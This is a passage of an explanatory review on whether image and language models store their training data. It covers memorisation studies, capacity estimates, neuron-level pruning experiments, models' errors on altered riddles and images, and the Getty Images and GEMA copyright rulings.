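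This fits Webster's finding that models copied images more often when the repeats had the same caption. Repetition seems to create an icon only when the name keeps appearing with the image and rarely with anything else. These are correlations for one model, though, and the count deliberately excluded near-duplicates of the original, so it can't show how much exact copies contribute.

### Twenty-six press photographs

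In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, Van Noord and Garcia (2025) reached a much more sceptical conclusion about whether famous images have a special influence. They chose 26 photographs, most from the twentieth century, including the flag-raising on Iwo Jima, Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother* and the man in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square. All 26 appear in LAION-5B, a web dataset used to train several image generators. They wrote three prompts for each photograph: its usual name, the name preceded by "A photograph of", and a description of the scene. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 each generated 50 pictures per prompt, 7,800 in all.

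They then ran the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 through an attribution detector, a network that estimates how likely it is that a given image influenced a generated one. Its database held about a million images plus the 26 originals. When the prompt described the scene, the detector gave the original a score of at least 1% for 18 of the 26 photographs. When the prompt used only the name, with or without "A photograph of" added, it did so for eight. Scores above 1% were often still low. The Iwo Jima photograph scored between 33% and 60% with every prompt, but *Migrant Mother* scored nothing by name and 2.8% by description.

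Eight volunteers also looked at pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and said whether they recognised the original image. They recognised 13% of those generated from names and 26% of those generated from descriptions. The moon landing was easy to recognise, but nobody recognised six of the photographs from either type of prompt. None of the pictures for *Migrant Mother* showed a white woman, although the woman in Lange's photograph was white. Van Noord and Garcia attribute this to the general associations of the word "migrant" overriding the particular image. They conclude that iconic photographs have no special status for these models.

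### Why the two studies disagree

Deduplication explains little here, even though it removes the repetition that makes an image iconic. Stable Diffusion 2 trained on deduplicated data and still produced recognisable versions of about half the still images in De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's test. Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data kept its duplicates, produced pictures about as similar to the 26 photographs as version 3.5 did (0.64 and 0.65 with names, 0.75 and 0.74 with descriptions).

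The prompts matter more. A painting's title is its official label, and captions repeat it. "Falling soldier", "Burning monk" and "Tank man" are names historians have given to photographs, but captions use the same ordinary words for many other things. Van Noord and Garcia noticed that prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced pictures that looked like cartoons or video games. "Iwo Jima" is a far more distinctive phrase, and its photograph was the only one with consistently strong influence, which agrees with the other study's result on distinctive titles.

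It also explains why descriptions helped in one study and hurt in the other. Van Noord and Garcia's descriptions often contain a new cue, such as "Che Guevara" for Alberto Korda's portrait *Guerrillero heroico*. The detector found no influence from that photograph when the prompt used its title, and 69% when it used the description. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic generated descriptions that avoided identifying the work, so their models received neither the title nor any other name for it.

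The attribution detector is the weakest part of the case against influence. It seems to respond mainly to subject matter, since it credited Kevin Carter's photograph of a starving child and a vulture with influencing a generated picture that showed the same subject in a different composition and style. The million images are a sample from a web collection, so the detector may have credited images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 never trained on. A count of 18 or eight out of 26 is therefore weak evidence about which outputs would have been different without the photograph.

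The sample probably accounts for some of the gap too, since older works were easier for the models and the oldest of the 26 photographs dates from 1936. The volunteers also had a harder task because they had to remember the original, while the judges in the larger study saw it next to the generated picture.

Even so, the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Van Noord and Garcia report average similarity, while De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic report the share of pictures with a similarity above 0.7. If half of a model's pictures scored 0.8 and half scored 0.5, the average would be 0.65 and the share above 0.7 would be 0.5, which is roughly what each study found for its own material. Both used CLIP, though perhaps in different versions. Fame alone evidently does not guarantee that a model will copy an image, and models may hardly reproduce a famous image that lacks a distinctive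 name.

### Concepts that crowd out others

Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, asked Stable Diffusion for a "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster". It repeatedly drew the Bavarian castle and almost never drew a coaster. Photographs of the castle nearly all show the same white towers against the Alps, whereas coasters come in many shapes, colours and materials. Jeong and Lee suspected that a concept with uniform training pictures becomes rigid and crowds out more varied ones.

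To measure this, they had a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) answer five yes-or-no questions about whether each concept was visible in the picture. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the two concepts, the dominance score is

$$\frac{C_1\,(5 - C_2)}{25} \times 100$$

A picture with an obvious castle and no sign of a coaster scores 100. One that gets five answers of "yes" for the castle and three for the coaster scores 40, just above the dominance threshold of 36. The researchers chose that threshold from prompts in which both concepts normally appear. They used it to collect 300 prompts from web captions that pair a landmark, artist or character with an everyday object and that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 favour the first concept. On Stable Diffusion XL, 85% of these prompts also exceeded the threshold, as did 67% on the generator PixArt.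 Because the researchers selected the prompts for this behaviour, these percentages do not measure how common it is.

Their controlled experiment bears on the mixed view, which predicts that the variety of a concept's pictures should matter even when their number stays the same. They taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 three new concepts, "sks castle" from pictures of Neuschwanstein, "sks mountain" from pictures of Machu Picchu and "sks arena" from pictures of the Colosseum. The string "sks" has almost no meaning of its own. For each concept they built five sets of 120 pictures, from nearly uniform to fairly varied, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set. They tested each model with 100 prompts that combined the new concept with another one, in both orders. Dominance tended to rise as the training pictures became more alike.

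The linear denoiser shows why this might happen. It pulls a noisy image towards the average more strongly when the training pictures vary less. At noise 5, a concept with a variance of 25 keeps half of the image's departure from the average, so another concept can still influence the picture. A concept with a variance of 1 keeps only 4%, so the estimate is close to the average. Real networks are more complicated, but the dominance does begin early, when noise is heavy. In the first step of generation, the word for the dominant concept drew the most attention in the relevant layers for 253 of the 300 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 162 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. In an example with the Colosseum and a pouch, "pouch" had a strong influence at first but lost it within a few steps.

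The experiment is limited to fine-tuning, two old models and three landmarks, and it measures crowding out rather than copying. Still, it holds the number of pictures constant, which the studies of famous works could not do. The model learns something close to a stored average when the pictures are uniform, and a concept it can combine with others when they are varied.

### How many pictures imitation takes

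Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated how many training pictures of a person or an artist's work a model needs before it can imitate them. Imitation here means producing a recognisable face or style, whether or not the picture matches any original. The team compared many people and artists who already appeared in the training data at different frequencies, because training many models from scratch, each with a different number of pictures of one person, would be enormously expensive.

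The researchers compiled lists of 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists. To count the training pictures for each name, they searched the captions. Only about 60% of the pictures they found showed the person or the artist's work, so they used a classifier to discard the rest. They then had each model generate 1,000 pictures per name and measured how similar these were to the ten closest training pictures. Finally, they sorted the names by number of training pictures and used an algorithm to find the first point at which similarity jumped, which they call the imitation threshold.

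| Model | Training images | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

When the team taught models new concepts with controlled numbers of pictures, the thresholds differed from these estimates by at most 10%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed slightly fewer pictures than the latent diffusion model, although it should have needed about 15 times as many if only a concept's share of the data mattered. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and training, but it suggests that learning a face from varied photographs does not follow the same rule as memorising one repeated image.

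A threshold of hundreds of pictures is hard to reconcile with simple retrieval, because a generator that only retrieved examples could produce a person's face after training on one photograph. The threshold suggests that the model pools many pictures, but it cannot show what form the pooled information takes, since a clustering model and a network that blends fragments might both need a few hundred pictures to get a face right.

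Verma and colleagues suggest that their estimates could help courts and developers, because a model should be unable to imitate anyone with fewer pictures than the threshold. But the threshold would be a poor guarantee of safety. Each estimate describes a whole group and may be wrong for any one person. The method also assumes that every picture contributes equally, which Jeong and Lee's results make doubtful. And a person with few photographs can still appear in a near-exact copy if one of those photographs has many duplicates.

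### Riddles with the trick removed

Researchers can test language models in the same way by slightly changing a famous text. In one popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that the riddle no longer needs a trick answer. They made 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning switched off. They also tested 100 people.

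| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. Accuracy fell least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the most accurate overall at 91%, and most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nosofsky's exemplar formula predicts this mistake. Suppose a model has stored 1,000 copies of the original riddle, with the horse as the answer, and 100 ordinary questions about days of the week. Suppose the altered riddle is at distance 1 from the original and 4 from the ordinary questions. With $c = 1$, the evidence for the horse is $1{,}000 \times e^{-1} = 368$ and the evidence for counting days is $100 \times e^{-4} = 1.8$. The formula predicts that the model will answer with the horse 99.5% of the time.

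Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the original riddles by giving them the first 40% of each and asking them to continue. The best model reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This link between a particular text and a particular error is good evidence that the models were using stored riddles.

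However, not every error requires a stored exemplar. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was not there. Some of these answers may have been the famous solution, but a model that invents a new trick is applying a learned abstraction, that riddles have tricks, too widely. The study scored both kinds of answer in one category, so it cannot show how many errors were of each kind.

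An earlier study, *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 11 models recite familiar solutions, using 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles in which the usual answer was wrong. The strongest models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variations, often repeating the stock solution with a confident explanation that no longer fitted. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but did not remove the gap. The 2026 results should therefore also be read with caution, because they describe the models' immediate answers, and the same models might do considerably better with time to reason.

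### Four stripes on a three-stripe logo

Vision-language models make a similar mistake with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to dogs, and added or removed stars on national flags. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count these features. The models counted perfectly on unaltered pictures of logos, animals, flags and games. On altered pictures they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. Accuracy was about 1% for birds with a third leg and 0.4% for altered car logos.

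Newer models do better on some tests, but the weakness remains. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures that differ in only one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two or four ears. The 16 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, below the open-weight Gemma 4 31B at 64.6%.

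The two studies used different pictures and different models, so the rise from 17% to about 50% does not measure progress. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly on 93.2% of normal pictures and 15.1% of altered ones, and 84.5% of its answers on altered pictures gave the count expected of a normal picture. But the same model was right on 85.1% of altered industrial pictures, so the bias toward familiar answers varies greatly with the subject.

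Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the effect. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so recognizing the picture, rather than reading the word, seems to trigger the usual answer. Blurring everything except the feature to count raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been altered. Letting four of the models reason at length raised it by 3.8 points. The models wrongly gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the researchers removed a leg, compared with 22% to 36% of the time when the researchers added something.

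A stored average and a store of examples would both produce these errors, because the average dog has four legs and so do nearly all remembered dogs. But fame cannot be the whole explanation. Vo and colleagues also drew new grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell. The models often gave the number that fit the pattern for that cell, even though no training picture could have contained those particular grids.

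## Whether a model's weights contain its examples

Outputs such as a wrong count of a dog's legs could come from either a stored average or stored examples, so some researchers have examined the weights directly. This requires deciding what "stored" means, since people use the word for three different properties.

People who say a model's weights contain its examples may mean that the model can reproduce an item, that the item sits in a part of the network that engineers could find and remove, or that the weights behind individual items are separate from those behind general knowledge. In Hintzman's MINERVA 2, which keeps one record for each experience, an engineer could delete a single memory and leave the others intact. The associative memory described earlier can return a stored pattern exactly, but nobody could delete just that pattern, because all its patterns use the same connections,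 which also produce the archetype. Extraction shows that large models can reproduce some items, but not where those items are in the network or whether they are separate from general knowledge.

### How much room the weights have

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights, and its developers trained it on about 160 million images. That is 5.6 weights per image, or 11 bytes at half precision (two bytes per weight), which is enough to store 11 letters of plain text.

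The network works on a version of each picture compressed to 16,384 numbers, so to store every picture it would have to fit about 2,900 numbers into each weight. No compression method could do this and still return recognisable copies of all the pictures.

But the average doesn't show how much of the network's capacity each image uses. The weights total about 1.8 gigabytes. If each of the 109 images that Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues extracted needed 50 kilobytes, about the size of a decent JPEG, together they would take up 0.3% of that. They may need much less, because a network that can already draw faces only has to store what distinguishes one portrait from others.

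### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity directly. They define the memorisation of a text $x$ as the number of bits that a trained model saves in encoding it, compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

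A negative saving counts as zero. Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of $10^{-24}$, or about 80 bits, and the trained model gives it one half, or 1 bit. The trained model then holds about 79 bits specific to that passage. By this measure, a model can also hold 20 of the 80 bits, which is information about the passage but not enough to reproduce it.

To find the most a network can memorize, researchers trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. General knowledge doesn't help predict random strings, so a model can do better than chance only by memorizing them. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million weights and trained for a million steps on datasets of different sizes.

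Total memorisation rose with the size of the training set and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. When trained on more strings than that, it memorised less of each one. Across the models, the limit averaged 3.51 bits per weight at half precision, and the headline figure is about 3.6. Full precision doubles the bits in every weight, but the average rose only to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

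The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is a rough guide, because other estimates differ. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight using synthetic facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's approach with a different family of small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and got about 0.8.

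Morris's team did not test image models. If the figure carried over to them, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have room for 20 bits per training image, fewer than the 27 needed just to give each of the 160 million images its own number.

Language models have even less room, on average, for each piece of training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which could hold about one bit for every 500 tokens. But ordinary compression shrinks a novel to about 200 kilobytes, and at 3.6 bits per weight Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31 gigabytes, enough for some 150,000 novels if it held nothing else. Lack of space therefore can't explain why the model memorised the first Harry Potter book but almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

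Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. Error on new text began to fall once the training set contained more information than the network could hold. With large enough sets, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. They suggest that a network that can't store every item separately has to share information between items, and so begins to generalise. This can't be the only route to generalisation, because Favero's diffusion models had about 30,000 weights per training image and still produced new pictures when training stopped early enough.

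### Neurons that set off a copy

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for where Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores its memorised images, searching the cross-attention layers, through which the caption influences the picture. For each of 500 memorised captions, their program NeMo switched off neurons that responded unusually strongly until different seeds no longer led to the same picture. It then switched the neurons back on one at a time and selected only those that affected this result.

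Images that the model copied whole depended on a median of four neurons, and 28 captions depended on just one. Switching these neurons off reduced the typical similarity between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 0.80. One neuron was involved in many pictures of people and another in several podcast covers, and together they accounted for 17% of the captions that produced whole copies.

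A neuron in these layers can't store the images by itself, because its 768 incoming weights take up about 1.5 kilobytes. That is far too little for a detailed photograph, let alone several podcast covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues recognise this and think the neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

Some of the same researchers then showed in *Finding DoRI* that models can still reproduce the images after NeMo removes the neurons that trigger them. They adjusted the numerical form of each caption, in 50 small steps, to make the pruned model draw the missing image. The pruned models could reproduce 20% of the images from the original captions and 99% from the adjusted ones. After pruning with another method, Wanda, the figures were 0% and 72%.

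The missing information must have come mostly from the weights, because the same 50 steps of adjustment recovered none of the images that the model had not memorised, and forcing out an arbitrary image took more than 500. This comparison matters because the adjustment could itself supply the picture. It uses the target image as its guide, and the numerical form of a caption has about 59,000 entries, more than the compressed picture.

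The team also started from 100 random points for a single image, and every one led to a working trigger. These triggers produced internal activity about as varied as captions for 100 different images did, so the pruning methods picked different weights depending on the trigger they started from. Retraining all the weights against many triggers at once did work, cutting the share of recoverable images to 2% without harming picture quality.

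The evidence that images are not stored in a few special neurons is stronger than the evidence that each image is spread over the whole network. The team compared activity only at the first denoising step, and different triggers could still activate the same parts of the network later on.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* traces how captions lead to copying by examining heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Memorised captions changed the behaviour of a few heads in the first layers far more than ordinary captions did. Suppressing the three most affected heads in each of those layers reduced copying substantially, while suppressing the three least affected had almost no effect.

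Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced part of the memorisation to how the model processes captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 expects 77 tokens and pads shorter captions by repeating an end-of-text marker. The text encoder's training concentrates the meaning of the whole caption in that marker, so the image network receives a short caption as a summary repeated dozens of times. In tests on 458 memorised captions, blanking out the words left the picture fairly similar to the original (0.42), but blanking out the padding removed the resemblance (0.07). Padding with exclamation marks instead and blanking out the remaining end marker stopped nearly all the copying, with little effect on ordinary captions.

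Kim and No also argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies less mainly because it uses a neutral filler, rather than because its developers deduplicated the data. The two changes came together, so comparing the versions can't separate their effects. Like NeMo, their fix acts on the trigger, so an image that no longer appears in response to its caption may still be in the weights.

### Separating recitation from reasoning

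The weights behind recitation in general might be distinct from those behind other abilities, even if nobody can find where a single item is stored. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split some of the model's weight matrices into components and ranked these by curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when a component changes, averaged over a large sample of text.

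Suppose curvature is averaged over a sample of 100 passages. A component that every passage relies on might contribute a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. A component used only to recite one passage might contribute 20 for that passage and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.2. Low average curvature therefore suggests that a component has a narrow use.

Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from three layers. The model had been able to complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a set of famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the figure fell to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

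| Task after the edit | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic seems to need narrow, precise components, either because the model has memorised sums or because exact calculation requires specialised machinery. The effect on facts fell in between and varied with how common they were. Accuracy on who runs which company dropped by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact hardly changed.

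The same edit gave a clearer result in an image classifier. The team had trained it with wrong labels on 10% of the pictures, which it could learn only by memorising them one by one. Before the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of these pictures and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. The classifier therefore already had the general knowledge to label most of these pictures correctly, even though it had memorised the wrong labels. The psychologists' mixed models propose something similar for people who know both a rule and its exceptions.

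The separation in language models is partial. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so the removed components had helped somewhat in predicting that text too.

### Data points when data are few, features when they are many

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, built a network small enough to show the whole change from storing examples to learning abstractions. Each input had 10,000 features, which can be thought of as properties such as "contains a lighthouse", and about ten were active at a time. The network compressed each input into two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane, and then reconstructed the input from those numbers alone.

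With few training examples, the points for the examples formed a regular polygon, one at each corner, while the directions for the features looked randomly scattered. With many examples, the pattern reversed. The directions for five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995 features. With intermediate numbers of examples, the arrangement was messy and the error on new inputs was highest.

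To measure this, they calculated what share of the available space each training example occupied. If $h_i$ is the point for example $i$ and $\hat{h}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the share is

$$D_i = \frac{\|h_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{h}_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

For five examples at the corners of a pentagon, the numerator is 1 and the sum in the denominator is 2.5, so each example gets 0.4 of a dimension and the five together take up both dimensions. In small training sets, the shares matched this calculation. In large training sets, the examples' shares shrank to almost nothing and the five features' shares grew.

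Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that the network switched to representing features once each feature had appeared in about ten examples. He also repeated one example in a training set of 30,000. Two or three copies changed nothing, but with five copies the network represented that example as one corner of the pentagon, with general features at the other four. The same weights then represented an individual example and abstractions in the same way, and repetition determined which example was included.

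This is the clearest picture yet of what the mixed view claims, but the network is extremely simple. The researchers also chose very sparse inputs of equal length, which make individual examples easy to tell apart. It is not known whether real models behave the same way.

### Getty Images in London, GEMA in Munich

Two courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model contains works from its training data. In London, the stock photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about copied outputs and about training, the latter for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

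Getty relied on a provision under which an article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty did not argue that the model stores its photographs, according to the law firm William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability replied that the model contains only learned parameters, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* on the law blog TechnoLlama. The High Court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains. But it held on 4 November that an infringing copy has to contain a copy, and found on the evidence that the model's weights never contained one.

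Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty received permission to appeal on this point on 16 December 2025. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

A week after the London ruling, a Munich court ruled on a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and held that this was already a reproduction under copyright law, whatever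 form the data took. It held that the chatbot's answers were a further reproduction.

The court also held that Germany's text and data mining exception covers copying to prepare training material but not the training itself, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). It found OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers because the prompts were so simple. The ruling is not final, and the appeal was pending at Munich's higher regional court in June 2026.

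The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had outputs that matched its lyrics and argued that the model contained them, whereas Getty made no such argument about its photographs. If the London case had been brought by the evangelist whose portrait Stable Diffusion reproduces, or by the photographer, the judge would have faced facts much closer to those in Munich. The legal questions also differed, since the London court applied British rules on imported articles and the Munich court asked whether OpenAI had made a reproduction. Neither outcome depended on where in the network a work might be stored.

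### Whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024) that, under copyright law, a model is a copy of every work it has memorised. They count a work as memorised if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. American law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine's help if necessary. A JPEG file counts as a copy of a photograph even though its numbers look nothing like the picture, and Cooper and Grimmelmann see no reason to treat the numbers in a network differently.

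They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which can copy films but contains none until a user puts in a tape. A memorised work is in the model before any user types a prompt. But this argument makes a model a copy only of the works it has memorised, and it doesn't settle whether that copy is unlawful, because a defence such as fair use may still apply.

AI companies reply that weights are statistical patterns, not works. *Finding DoRI* gives this some support, since nobody can point to the part of the network that is a memorized photograph. But an associative memory also has no separate part for each item it stores, and it still returns the item exactly. A pattern specific enough to regenerate a whole novel from its opening words is hard to distinguish from an encoding of the novel.

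A better objection is that people can coax a model into producing almost anything, so the ability to produce a work proves little. Cooper and colleagues, for example, used a published search method to find a prompt that made Llama 2 13B output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also produced a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Whether an output shows that the weights contain a work depends on how much of the information comes from the prompt. A specially optimised prompt can hold enough information to produce a single sentence, but a few opening words cannot hold the information in 304 pages, so the text of the Harry Potter book must have come from Llama 3.1 70B.

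Partly memorised passages are harder to classify. Cooper describes memorised text as stored "in some form" in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it. But if a passage would take longer than the age of the universe to appear in the model's output, people cannot perceive it or reproduce it with a machine in any ordinary sense. A model could therefore hold real information about a book without being a copy of it.

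Engineers can also make a work harder to extract without deleting it from the model. After NeMo's pruning, most memorised images no longer appeared in response to their captions, but adjusted captions recovered 99% of them. If a copy is anything from which someone could reconstruct the work, the pruned model is still a copy of those images. But a claimant who had to prove this with simple prompts, as GEMA did, would have much less evidence.
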